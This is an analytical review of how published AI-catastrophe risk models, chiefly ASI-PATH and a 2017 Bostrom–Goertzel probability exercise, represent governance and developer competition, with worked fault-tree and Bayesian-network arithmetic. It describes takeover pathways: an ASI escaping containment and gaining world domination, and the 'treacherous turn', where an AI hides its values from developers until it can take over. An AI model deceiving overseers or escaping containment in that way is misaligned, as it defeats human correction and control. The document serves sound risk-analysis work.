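# How published models of AI catastrophe represent governance, competition and other background conditions

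## What a background condition is, and how risk diagrams can include one

Since the mid-2010s, researchers have published several models of how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a global catastrophe. Each model breaks the catastrophe into smaller events, such as someone building a very capable system or an attempt to contain it failing, and shows how those events combine. Some of the models are only diagrams, while others also give a probability. The types of diagram mostly come from engineering and decision analysis, where people had already used them for decades to study missiles, nuclear plants and business investments.

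Governance is hard to place in such a diagram. Poor governance weakens several safeguards at once. Developers test less thoroughly because nobody checks their tests, and outside reviewers lack the access and authority to catch what the developers missed. Yet poor governance is not one of the steps by which an AI system does harm. Competition between developers is similarly hard to place, since it can shorten testing, hurry deployment and discourage anyone from pausing.

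A background condition is a lasting state of the world that changes the probability of several later events without being a catastrophe itself. Weak governance, for example, can last ten years without anyone coming to harm, whereas the release of an unsafe system is an event that happens on a particular day. Reliability engineers make a related distinction. They describe component failures by how often they occur per year, but Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, notes that analysts often give an enabling condition a fixed probability, such as the proportion of time during which it holds.

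### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to the events that could produce it. Here the top event is a catastrophe caused by AI, or some step on the way to one. At the foot stand the basic events, which the analyst does not break down further and for which someone has to supply probabilities. In between are gates. The event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events below it occur; above an OR gate, one is enough. (An event tree runs the other way. As Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it, the analyst begins with a trigger and maps the branching consequences.)

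A very small fault tree might have "a dangerous AI system goes into use" at the top, an AND gate beneath it, and two basic events beneath the gate: "the developer's own testing misses the danger" and "outside review misses the danger". The gate is an AND because either safeguard, working properly, would have stopped the system. Call the two failures A and B. If they are independent, so that learning of one does not change the probability of the other, the arithmetic is short:

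- AND gate: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)
- OR gate: P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

The OR gate would apply if the two safeguards blocked different routes to the same disaster, such as a reckless release and theft of the system, because the failure of either safeguard would then allow the disaster.

The usual method of building a fault tree tends to put background conditions at the bottom of the tree or leave them out. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) instructs the analyst to look at each step for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above, and never to skip a step. Weak governance does not meet these criteria, because it is remote from the accident, the accident could happen without it, and it does not guarantee the accident. An analyst can still include it. The handbook has a symbol for a condition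 attached to a gate and another for something that is normally expected to occur and is not a fault. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which introduced an early fault tree for AI catastrophe called ASI-PATH, allows a node to stand for a condition as well as for an event.

The analyst may also leave governance outside the diagram altogether. Every analysis has an outer boundary, and the nuclear regulator's manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), treats the choice of boundary as perhaps the most vital decision in defining a system. Its example is a household with bad television reception. The state of the ionosphere affects the reception, but nobody adjusting a roof antenna can sensibly model it. Anything outside the boundary still acts on the system as an input. If an AI model leaves governance outside,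 governance stays fixed at whatever quality the author had in mind when choosing the numbers, and a reader may have no way to find out what that was.

### One condition behind two failures

The problem with the small tree above is that it assumes events are independent. Portinale and Bobbio (2013), in *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis*, call this assumption the major weak point of fault tree analysis. Two safeguards under the same government, for example, are clearly not independent.

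Suppose governance is weak with probability 0.5 and strong otherwise. Each of two safeguards fails with probability 0.5 if governance is weak and 0.1 if it is strong, and the two failures are independent given the state of governance. Each safeguard then fails 30% of the time overall (half of 0.5 plus half of 0.1). An analyst who knows only that figure and multiplies gets 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for the probability that both fail. The correct figure is found by calculating that probability separately for weak and strong governance, then averaging the two results.

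| | Probability of this state | Both safeguards fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance weak | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Governance strong | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Correct overall figure | | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Figure if assumed independent | | 0.09 | 0.51 |

So the independence assumption understates the chance of a double failure by almost a third. For the OR gate, it overstates the chance of at least one failure, giving 0.51 instead of the correct 0.47, because failures cluster in bad years and fewer years have exactly one. Jahanian gives the general rule for an OR gate as P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B). The first two terms stay at 0.3 each, so the two errors are the same size: whatever the shared condition adds to the chance of a double failure is subtracted from the chance of at least one.

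If governance is weak with probability w, and each safeguard fails with probability a under weak governance and b under strong governance, the correct AND figure exceeds the one that assumes independence by w(1 − w)(a − b)². Here that error is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.04. The error disappears if governance makes no difference to the safeguards (a = b) or if the state of governance is certain (w is 0 or 1). An author who fixes that state in advance can therefore multiply the failure probabilities, at least as far as this one condition is concerned. But the result then holds only for that state, and in the example it is 25 times higher under weak governance (0.25) than under strong governance (0.01).

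Adding safeguards makes the mistake worse. With a third safeguard of the same kind, multiplication gives a 0.027 chance of all three failing, but the correct figure is 0.063, more than twice as high. Stamatelatos and colleagues give a starker example, which they describe as representative of actual situations. Three redundant components each fail with probability one in a thousand, so the chance of all three failing independently is one in a billion. If just 1% of the failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a manufacturing flaw or a maintenance error, the chance becomes one in a hundred thousand, which is 10,000 times what multiplication gives.

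Engineers use the term "common cause" for a condition that raises the probability of several failures, so that they tend to occur together. The NASA handbook uses the term more narrowly, for causes that the tree does not model explicitly. Weak governance is a common cause in the broad sense, whether or not a risk diagram includes it.

A fault tree can represent such a cause if the cause is entered, under the same identifier, at each place where it acts. The NASA handbook does this for a human error that can disable several components, so Portinale and Bobbio seem to go too far in holding that a fault tree cannot model a power supply that can fail in a way that damages the processors it feeds. The same method works for governance. Each safeguard is given two routes to failure: a fault of its own, with probability 0.1, or weak governance together with a weakness, present with probability 4/9,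 that only weak governance exposes. These numbers reproduce the example exactly. "Weak governance" now appears twice in the tree, and the analyst has to remember that both appearances are the same event, because calculating upwards gate by gate as if they were separate gives 0.09 again.

### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network the shared condition is a single node. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain variables, joined by arrows that never form a loop, in which each variable has a probability for every combination of its parents' values. (A variable's parents are the ones with arrows pointing to it.) The network for the example has three nodes. "Governance" has no parents and a probability of 0.5 of being weak. One arrow runs from it to "testing fails" and another to "outside review fails", and each of those has a small table: 0.5 if governance is weak, 0.1 if strong. The probability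 of any complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

P(G, A, B) = P(G) × P(A given G) × P(B given G)

The probability that governance is weak and both safeguards fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probability that governance is strong and both fail is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005, so the total probability that both fail is 0.13. This calculation needs no separate correction for the common cause, because the diagram's arrows from governance to the safeguards already represent it.

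Portinale and Bobbio show that any fault tree can be converted mechanically into a network of this kind, in which each gate becomes a node whose table contains only zeros and ones. The conversion also removes some restrictions. A node can have more than two values, so governance could be weak, middling or strong. A gate can be uncertain, so that disaster usually, but not always, follows when every listed safeguard fails. The network can also be used to infer the likely causes of an observed failure. In their case study of an industrial controller with three processors, each processor has a probability of about 0.18 of being faulty, which rises to 0.38 once the whole controller is known to have failed.

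These freedoms require more probabilities. A safeguard that depends on governance, competition and public concern, each with two values, needs eight probabilities instead of one. AI catastrophe has no failure records to supply them, so they come from elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, or from the author's own judgment.

### Decision nodes and chance nodes

An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions. Howard and Matheson (2005), in *Influence Diagram Retrospective*, date its invention to the mid-1970s. The diagram's uncertain variables are chance nodes, each with a probability. A decision node has no probability, because someone chooses its value. *Welldefined Decision Scenarios* (2013) distinguishes chance nodes, which stand for events outside the decision maker's direct control, from decision nodes, which stand for actions within it. Many influence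 diagrams also have a node for how much the decision maker values each outcome. A small influence diagram for the present example would keep the network's three nodes and add a decision node, "set up a review board?", with an arrow to "outside review fails".

An author can draw governance as a chance node or a decision node, and the choice determines what the model can calculate. With governance as a chance node, the example gives one overall probability of a double failure, 0.13. With governance as a decision node, it gives two probabilities, 0.25 if someone chooses weak governance and 0.01 if someone chooses strong, but no estimate of which choice is more likely. This suits a legislature deciding whether to fund an inspectorate better than it suits a forecaster. A decision node also assumes that someone makes the choice, but "the quality of AI governance" is the joint product of many governments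 and companies, none of which controls it directly. A review board is a more natural decision node than governance as a whole.

### Observing a condition and changing it

A probability that is right for forecasting can be wrong for policy, because observing that a condition holds is different from making it hold. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a thesis chapter on modelling AI risk with Bayesian networks, uses the textbook example of rain, a lawn sprinkler and wet grass, where the weather affects whether the sprinkler runs. Someone who sees the sprinkler running learns something about the weather, but someone who turns it on does not. The standard notation for the second case uses the word "do", as in P(wet grass given do(sprinkler on)).

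The same is true of the two safeguards, testing and outside review. Learning that testing has failed raises the probability of weak governance from 0.5 to 0.83, which raises the probability that outside review will fail from 0.3 to 0.43. If the developer instead switches off its tests in a randomly ordered drill, the shutdown is not evidence of weak governance, and the probability that outside review will fail stays at 0.3.

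The distinction matters more for governance itself. Suppose governance has no effect on the safeguards, and public concern about AI drives both. Where concern is high, governments legislate and developers take care, and where it is low, neither happens. Every number in the table above could stay the same, and strong governance would still be correlated with reliable safeguards. But if a government passed the same laws when public concern was low, the safeguards would fail half the time. A diagram with an arrow from governance to the safeguards would therefore give the correct total risk but wrongly show that reform would reduce it.

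An arrow in an influence diagram does not necessarily mean that one variable causes another. Lumina's *Simple influence diagram*, a help page for its modelling software Analytica, says an arrow means that knowing the first variable would directly affect one's beliefs about the second, and that it need not imply a cause. In *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, Heckerman and Shachter (1995) judged influence diagrams inadequate for representing causal dependence, though good enough for making decisions under uncertainty. *Agent Incentives* (2021) explicitly assumes that the arrows are causal and calls the result a causal influence diagram. Any claim that better governance would lower the risk of AI catastrophe by some amount needs that assumption, whether or not its author states it.

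### The devices in the published models

ASI-PATH, by Barrett and Baum, represents governance as decision nodes, such as whether to set up review boards for risky research. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project of 2021–22 (MTAIR) represents it as chance nodes and includes a module on racing between developers. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's six-premise argument has no separate premise for governance or competition, and both are instead part of the reasoning behind his probabilities. In "survival stories", which are accounts of how humanity might survive, governance is one of the safeguards that may fail. In risk assessments that follow one pathway at a time, from a trigger to a harm, the state of the world is mostly an assumption behind the estimates. In race models, the level of safety effort is endogenous, meaning that it is determined within the model, as the result of a contest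 between developers.

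## ASI-PATH: governance as a set of interventions

Barrett and Baum designed ASI-PATH to help people decide how to make a catastrophe less likely, so its diagram represents governance as actions somebody could take, such as setting up a review board. Barrett and Baum discuss weak institutions and competition between developers mostly in the surrounding text, which has no effect on how events combine in the diagram.

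The model concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the authors define as AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It covers one scenario, in five steps:

1. Humans create a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own hardware or software.
2. The seed AI produces a more intelligent AI, which produces a still more intelligent one, and so on. This is the takeoff.
3. The takeoff results in one or more ASIs.
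4. The ASI gains a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, meaning a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.
5. The ASI uses that advantage to cause a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction.

The catastrophe in step 5 is the top event of the fault tree. Barrett and Baum leave "major global catastrophe" undefined because the definition depends on moral questions they did not want to settle. They assume that an ASI having the power to dominate the world is not itself a catastrophe, but accept that others could dispute this. The tree therefore needs one branch for how the ASI gets its power and another for how it uses that power.

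An AND gate joins the two branches, each of which requires three conditions, so the catastrophe happens only if all six hold. For an ASI to gain the advantage, a takeoff to superintelligence must be possible, someone must create a seed AI, and containment must fail. For its actions to be unsafe, human attempts to make its goals safe must fail, the AI must not make its own goals safe, and nothing must deter it. Three of these conditions depend heavily on what people do: creating the seed AI, containing it and giving it safe goals. Governance is not itself a condition, but all the interventions in the model act on those three.

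### Where the interventions attach

ASI-PATH has five decision nodes, which Barrett and Baum chose by drawing heavily on a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy. They said that governments, companies, universities, funding bodies, civil society and AI researchers could all intervene.

| Decision node | What it acts on |
|---|---|
| Review boards | Every bottom node under "Seed AI is created", and "ASI is created without superintelligence containment" |
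| Encourage safety | 30 ways in which attempts to make the AI's goals safe can fail |
| Enhance humans | Three forms of slow takeoff |
| AI confinement | "ASI escapes superintelligence containment" |
| AI enforcement | "ASI escapes superintelligence containment" |

Review boards are the closest thing to a regulator in the model. A board would judge how risky projects are, and could then forbid some, move money towards safer ones or set guidelines for publication. The paper compares these boards to the US Department of Health and Human Services, which reviews risky biomedical research to decide whether to fund it and what safety procedures to require.

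Developers might reach a seed AI by building a general AI about as capable as a human, a narrower system that is good at AI research, a partial imitation of the brain, a complete emulation of one, or something else. Barrett and Baum drew a separate arrow from "review boards" to each bottom node, rather than a single arrow to "Seed AI is created", because a board might do well against one kind of project and badly against another. A partial imitation of the brain could need a large dedicated project, which a board would presumably notice, whereas an AI that emerged from existing networks such as the internet would be harder to review. Since the routes are alternatives, a board that closes all but one of them has not prevented a seed AI. Whole brain emulation, however, needs three steps (scanning a brain, translating the scan into digital form and simulating the result), so stopping any one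 of them closes that route.

The other arrow from the boards goes to containment, which covers any measure that keeps an ASI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Developers might limit the takeoff or contain the resulting ASI. Containing a finished ASI fails if nobody tried it or if the ASI escapes. A board could address the first failure by requiring every project to have some form of containment.

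How much that requirement would achieve depends on a gate that Barrett and Baum describe in two incompatible ways. They first write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* superintelligence containment fails, and then that it fails if a seed AI takes off *and* the resulting ASI is not contained. They must mean the second. Every ASI in this scenario comes from a takeoff, so under the first reading, containing it afterwards could never prevent the failure, and the boards' requirement would be pointless.

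"Encourage safety" means promoting research into AI safety by funding it, building open platforms for it or cultivating norms of responsibility. It has 30 arrows because the model has 30 nodes for failures to give an AI safe goals. The authors distinguish three approaches: proving mathematically before launch that the goals will be safe, training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff, and any other approach. Each can fail in five ways: nobody attempts it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 nodes. The authors suggest that encouragement might be fairly effective at getting developers to attempt a proof before launch, but fairly ineffective at correcting a mistaken theory once takeoff has begun, when there may be no time to develop a better one.

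Enhancing humans, for instance with brain-computer interfaces, affects only slow takeoffs. People with greater abilities might keep up with an AI that improves gradually, but a fast takeoff by definition gives humans no opportunity to intervene. The last two nodes are mainly technical. Confinement means building restrictions into an AI, such as disconnecting it from the world, and enforcement means using some AIs to stop others from gaining the advantage.

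Barrett and Baum define containment broadly enough to include measures taken by the rest of society, but they say in a footnote that they do not model those measures as interventions. A legal power to shut down data centres in an emergency would seem to be such a measure, and ASI-PATH has no decision node for it.

### What the text adds about boards, races and timing

Barrett and Baum recognize that review boards might not work. A board has to judge correctly how risky research is, which could be difficult. One country's board may have no authority over research in another, although a treaty could help. Any board could also overlook a secret project. They note that encouraging safety research is easier than setting up a board because it can be done informally, but that informal encouragement may lack institutional clout.

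The diagram has no node for a treaty or for the share of projects beyond a board's reach. An analyst who put numbers on the arrows would have to account for both in those numbers. Two analysts could therefore agree that boards halve the chance of a seed AI even if they had very different boards in mind.

Competition between developers appears in the tree only within "adversary failure", where an AI's goals become unsafe because somebody interferes. The adversary could be a rogue member of the development team, another AI, or an outside party such as a competing ASI team or "a misguided governing body". Rivalry can also lead a developer to rush its own safety work, but the tree has no node for that. An analyst could allow for it by raising the probabilities of "no attempt" and "implementation failure", but the diagram would not show that the two changes have the same cause.

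The same gap affects containment. Barrett and Baum give three examples of why developers might not use it: they lack the ability, they believe it would not work, or they want the ASI to gain the advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) lists reasons why developers might voluntarily release an AI, starting with economic benefit or competitive pressure. Leaving this reason out is not an error, since Barrett and Baum offered only examples, but a reader who relied on ASI-PATH alone could conclude that missing containment is a matter of competence and intentions.

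The ASI-PATH paper also mentions a race when describing the dispute over mathematical proofs of safety. Requiring a proof could delay the launch of a seed AI. Training the AI towards safe goals during takeoff could allow an earlier launch, which a developer might want "in the context of a race between competing AI projects". Supporters of proofs reply that developers who skip them may wrongly believe that an AI's goals will stay safe outside its training environment.

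Citing other authors, Barrett and Baum suggest that a seed AI created earlier would probably take off more slowly, because hardware and programming languages would be less advanced, and that a slower takeoff is easier to contain. But an earlier launch also leaves less time to make the AI's goals safe. If competition brings the date forward, it therefore makes one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely.

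Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a race has an even chance of leading to an early seed AI. If the seed AI comes early, containment fails with probability 0.4 and goal safety with probability 0.8. If it comes late, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Overall, containment fails with probability 0.5 and goal safety with probability 0.6, which multiply to 0.30. The correct chance that both fail is the average of 0.4 × 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.28. Multiplying the overall probabilities gives too high an answer here because an early seed AI makes containment less likely to fail but goal safety more likely to fail. It would give too low an answer if a common cause, such as weak governance, made both failures more likely. A model that leaves out competition is therefore not necessarily too optimistic.

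### Whether a decision can make failures correlate

Since someone sets the value of a decision node, it may seem that a decision can change several branches at once but cannot make their failures correlate. For the decision itself, this is right. Take the two places where review boards act, and suppose that without a board the chance is 0.6 that someone builds a dangerous seed AI and 0.6 that its developers would omit containment. With a board, suppose that both fall to 0.2. If nothing else connects the two failures, then for either value d of the decision:

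P(A and B given d) = P(A given d) × P(B given d)

The chance of both failures is 0.36 without a board and 0.04 with one. The board changes the probability of each failure, but with or without it, the chance of both is the product of the two probabilities. Everyone already knows whether there is a board, so learning that someone has built a dangerous seed AI gives no further information about containment.

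This result depends on who is using the model. Barrett and Baum describe the values of decision variables as "determined by decisions informed by the model", which fits a legislature considering whether to create a board, but not a company trying to predict what the legislature will do. If the company thinks a board is as likely as not, it should assign each failure a probability of 0.4, and both together a probability of 0.20, the average of 0.36 and 0.04. Multiplying 0.4 by 0.4 would give only 0.16. The failures are correlated again because the legislature's decision node is a chance node for the company. Since Barrett and Baum name at least six kinds of actor who might intervene, most users of the model would be in the company's position for most of the decisions.

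The two failures are also correlated if a board exists but its competence is uncertain. Suppose that the board is competent with probability 0.5, and that an incompetent board is no better than none. The chance of both failures is again 0.20. The legislature would be wrong to multiply the two failure rates and conclude that its board cuts the risk from 0.36 to 0.16, because a board that misjudges research at one stage is likely to misjudge it at the other. Barrett and Baum have doubts about whether boards can evaluate research, which suggests that competence is a serious uncertainty, but their decision node covers only whether to have a board. To represent its competence, they would have needed a chance node with arrows to both failures.

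A decision can also carry correlation if it responds to events. Governments often create regulators after accidents, and a board set up because of a warning sign depends on whatever caused that sign. Influence diagrams can show this dependence with arrows into the decision node. The interventions in ASI-PATH are simpler because Barrett and Baum describe only their effects on other nodes.

A decision node creates no correlation itself, but it can easily hide a chance node that does. This matters when someone assigns probabilities. In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) multiplied six probabilities, one for each condition, to get the probability of catastrophe. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) note that published work on quantifying AI risk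 tends to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events, so ASI-PATH is not unusual in this respect.

### "AND/OR?" gates

Barrett and Baum were more careful about uncertainty when modelling safety measures. A second version of their goal-safety branch divides the measures into those that developers build in before launch and those they take during takeoff. The first group contains goals that will be safe in the finished ASI, goals that stay stable as it improves, openness to training during takeoff, and any other measures. They did not know which combinations would be enough, so they created a gate marked "AND/OR?".

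The gate appears twice. At the top, AND would mean that attempts fail only if the measures before launch and those during takeoff both fail. OR would mean that failure at either stage is enough, for example because training during takeoff works only on an AI whose designers made it open to training. The same problem arises at the lower gate, which combines the four measures before launch. That gate is AND if any one measure is enough, and OR if all four are necessary (safe goals may be useless if they are not also stable).

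Barrett and Baum liken this to putting a probability distribution on an uncertain number, except that the uncertainty concerns the structure of the model. An analyst can calculate the result for each combination of gates and, if willing, give each combination a probability. The choice of gate can change the result greatly. If each of the four measures fails independently with probability 0.2, an AND gate gives a 0.0016 chance of failure and an OR gate gives 0.59. Halving each measure's failure probability would lower the OR figure only to 0.34. In a case like this, learning which gate is correct would be more useful than improving the estimates for the measures.

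Barrett and Baum could have asked the same thing about governance. Perhaps one country's review board is enough because that country hosts all the serious projects. Or perhaps every country with a capable developer needs a board, and a single country without one is enough for failure. Boards and safety research may be able to substitute for each other, or research may be useless unless a board makes developers apply it. Barrett and Baum discuss boards' limited reach in the text, so they saw at least part of this problem. But they drew interventions as arrows, which have no gates to mark with a question mark, so the format let them express doubt about how safety measures combine more easily than doubt about how institutions combine.

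The difference is reasonable because researchers were openly disagreeing about proofs and training, and Barrett and Baum wanted to represent that disagreement. They meant the decision nodes only to illustrate how an analyst could add interventions.

### What they could conclude without probabilities

ASI-PATH was presented without probability estimates, and each event in it either happens or does not. The model still supports some conclusions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers in other industries, who use fault trees for numerical estimates, also use them qualitatively to find "minimal cut sets", the smallest combinations of basic events that bring about the top event. In ASI-PATH every such combination has to satisfy all six conditions, so an intervention that reliably blocked one condition would prevent this kind of catastrophe.

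The diagram also shows where each intervention would have to work. Review boards affect two of the six conditions, while safety research, as drawn, affects one. Barrett and Baum add that the model can help people identify early events to monitor and the main uncertainties. They consider it a key uncertainty which combination of measures is needed for safe goals.

The number of arrows an intervention has does not measure its importance. "Encourage safety" has 30 because Barrett and Baum divided the failure of goal safety into 30 parts. A coarser division would have given it fewer arrows without making research any less valuable. The tree cannot rank the interventions either, and Barrett and Baum accept in their summary of the model that effectiveness cannot be estimated without probabilities. Touzet and colleagues say more bluntly, about models in general, that scenarios without estimates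 cannot support real decisions about trade-offs.

Even with a complete set of probabilities, we could not tell how much of the risk comes from bad governance. If the arrows represent causes, we could compare a world with review boards to the same world without them. But lacking review boards is not the same as being badly governed. Estimates for the world without them would already include assumptions about existing laws, rivalry between companies and relations between countries, and these could differ between experts. Bad government appears as a cause of failure only under "adversary failure", which would not help much because it combines interference by governments, rivals, employees and AIs into a single probability.

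### Governance outside the diagram

Barrett and Baum say more about institutions in a companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017). They distinguish two ways of reducing the risk: building safety into the ASI and managing the people who develop it. They concentrate on the second, partly because developing ASI resembles developing other emerging technologies, including synthetic biology, on which they had also worked. They assume that developers do not usually intend harm, and that the danger comes from accidents and unintended consequences.

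The chapter describes the risk as having "the dynamics of a race" because society must develop adequate safety measures before it develops ASI to avoid a catastrophe. It treats rivalry between developers separately, listing an "arms race" among potentially important factors, along with the risk that government intervention backfires. According to the chapter, estimating the risk would require the probabilities of ASI and of safety measures arriving at different times. ASI-PATH has no dates, so it cannot represent this race. As a partial remedy, the chapter suggests an event tree that gives each year from 2015 to 2100 its own probability of a breakthrough.

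The paper also describes three groups of policies, each with serious drawbacks. Governments and companies could regulate risky research and seek treaties, but regulation could be expensive, could impede harmless work and would be unlikely to win universal agreement. Security agencies could covertly attack dangerous projects, as they reportedly did with the Stuxnet virus against Iran's nuclear programme. Such an attack might slow a project, or might provoke a popular backlash and make the project's leaders more determined. Governments, companies and foundations could also pay for safety measures, but experts disagree about which ones to develop, and some may take longer to develop than ASI.

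These policies could also interfere with one another. The chapter warns that covert attacks would give dangerous projects an incentive to avoid detection, and the ASI-PATH paper says that review boards might overlook secret projects. An aggressive security agency could therefore weaken a review board. ASI-PATH could not show this because it has no node for covert action or secrecy.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Barrett and Baum treat government behaviour as something to predict. They compare safety research with "relinquishment", meaning that major governments prevent anyone from developing ASI. Relinquishment might greatly reduce the risk, but it could be expensive to enforce and would give up whatever benefits ASI might bring. Barrett and Baum add that these drawbacks could make governments less likely to choose it. Modellers use chance nodes for this kind of judgment, but ASI-PATH has no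 place for it because it represents governance as a set of options.

The ASI-PATH paper proposes asking ASI experts about the structure of a model and experts in technological forecasting about its parameters, such as the time and money a development usually takes. Neither group is an obvious authority on whether a country will create a regulator or whether rival companies will honour an agreement.

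Barrett and Baum called the model "ASI-PATH 1.0" and expected to revise it. They described the goal-safety part as exploratory, limited the model to one much-discussed scenario, and conceded that it is wrong, as all models are. They argued that established methods still apply to a new technology when the danger arises from people interacting with things they have built, and that uncertainty calls for care in estimating numbers but is no reason not to try. The companion chapter makes a more modest case that analysis is worthwhile even if it never reaches rigorous numbers, because its most useful results are often the new insights and better communication that come from people of different disciplines thinking through a problem in a structured way. This is a fair defence of ASI-PATH, but such discussion can only be as broad as the diagram it starts from, and a group working through this one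 would spend far longer on the ways a mathematical proof can fail than on why a developer might rush.

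## ASI-PATH with numbers: the Bostrom–Goertzel disagreement

In 2017 Baum and colleagues assigned probabilities to the six conditions at the top of the ASI-PATH tree. They left out the branches beneath those conditions and the arrows from interventions, so this version doesn't include review boards. They wanted to show how an outsider could form a view of the risk when experts disagree. Their example was a dispute between Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trying to build systems with human-level abilities, who thought Bostrom exaggerated the danger.

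### Three disputes and their numbers

Bostrom and Goertzel disagree about whether people could recognize an AI's bad values in time to correct them. In Bostrom's "treacherous turn", a moderately intelligent AI realizes that its developers would reprogram it if they knew what it wanted, so it behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel replies that sustaining this deception would be too hard for an AI less intelligent than the people watching it. It would do something objectionable before it had learned both what people object to and how to hide such behavior. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble". They connect the dispute to the probability that containment fails, because an AI is easier to contain early on, when it is less able to resist.

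Bostrom and Goertzel also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI values that people would want. Bostrom argues that human values are much harder to specify than a simple goal such as counting grains of sand. Goertzel, drawing on Kaj Sotala, accepts that they are harder to learn than most concepts, but points out that AI systems are getting better at learning complex things. Baum and colleagues add that nearly all humans have acceptable values and almost none could take over the world, so acceptable values may also be easier to achieve in an AI than the ability to take over the world. They admit that AI minds could be too different from human ones for this comparison to hold.

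The last dispute is about whether an AI with bad values would improve them by itself. Bostrom thinks it would protect its goals, since a future self with other goals would not pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that nearly all superintelligent minds might converge on the same values, such as joy, growth and choice. But he concedes that values this abstract could allow much that people now find abhorrent.

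| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom | Weight on Goertzel | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.51 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.905 |

Baum and colleagues set all of these numbers themselves, without eliciting any. They chose the probabilities by reading Bostrom's and Goertzel's arguments and trying to represent them faithfully, and the weights are their own judgment of who is right. They say they made the estimates with little effort, largely for illustration, and expect to revise them significantly.

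The containment figures differ by only 0.1 because recognizing bad values is one part of containment, which also depends on the speed of takeoff and on measures to hold a finished ASI. The other two disputes bear directly on their conditions, so Baum and colleagues allowed larger differences. In setting the weights, they favored Goertzel on the first two disputes, partly because AI could already learn complex tasks like face recognition but was nowhere near outwitting humans with a web of lies. That observation was about 2017 systems, so anyone using the model now would need to check it again. They favored Bostrom on the third dispute because they saw no reason for AIs with different designs and experiences to converge on the same values.

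### Combining the numbers

For each condition n, Baum and colleagues take a weighted average of the two probabilities, then multiply the averages:

P(catastrophe) = product over n of (weight on Bostrom × Bostrom's probability + weight on Goertzel × Goertzel's probability)

The paper assumes that the other three conditions hold with certainty: a takeoff to superintelligence is possible, someone creates a seed AI, and nothing deters the ASI. The resulting probability of catastrophe is 0.51 × 0.55 × 0.905, or about 0.25. Using only Bostrom's positions gives 0.51, using only Goertzel's gives 0.10, and weighting the two equally gives 0.26.

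Bostrom's and Goertzel's results differ by a factor of about five, the product of 1.2 from containment, 2.25 from human attempts at safe goals and 1.9 from the AI's own goals. The dispute over the treacherous turn, which may be the most vivid of the three, hardly affects the answer because the chosen values for containment differ by only 0.1.

The figure for equal weights assumes that the disputes are independent, so that Bostrom being right about one doesn't change the chance that he is right about the others. An observer who thought one of the two men was right about every dispute, but had no idea which, should average 0.51 and 0.10 to get 0.31. Baum and colleagues divide their support between the two, so they clearly don't think either man is right about everything. But they cite face recognition as evidence for Goertzel on two disputes, and if they have misread that evidence, both weights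 are wrong.

It may also be better not to average the two experts' views at all. In their companion chapter, Barrett and Baum had warned that experts may differ because their fundamental assumptions differ, in which case an average hides what matters. This seems true of Bostrom and Goertzel, so the separate results of 0.51 and 0.10 are probably more informative than the combined 0.25.

Baum and colleagues give further reasons to distrust that figure. They think it is far from certain that anyone will create a seed AI, and accounting for this would lower the figure. Some of their inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and a very low value for any one condition would make the product very low. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be mistaken, and allowing for other positions could move the result almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

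### How strongly to confine an AI

Baum and colleagues then use the model to consider how strictly to confine an AI, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet. Strong confinement makes containment less likely to fail. But an AI may need contact with people to learn what they value, so confinement could make people more likely to fail at giving it safe goals.

The 2017 analysis improves on the original diagram because one decision changes two of the six conditions, in opposite directions. In the original, confinement affected only the chance of escape. Barrett and Baum had mentioned in a footnote that connecting an AI to the world might sometimes be safer, but their diagram had no arrow for this effect.

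Baum and colleagues give no formula for how either probability depends on the strength of confinement, and say that estimating one is beyond their scope. The structure of the model does imply a rule, however. If c is the strength of confinement, the risk is proportional to

P(containment fails, given c) × P(human attempts at safe goals fail, given c)

The best value of c minimizes this product. Cutting the first probability by a fifth leaves the product unchanged if it also raises the second by a quarter, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

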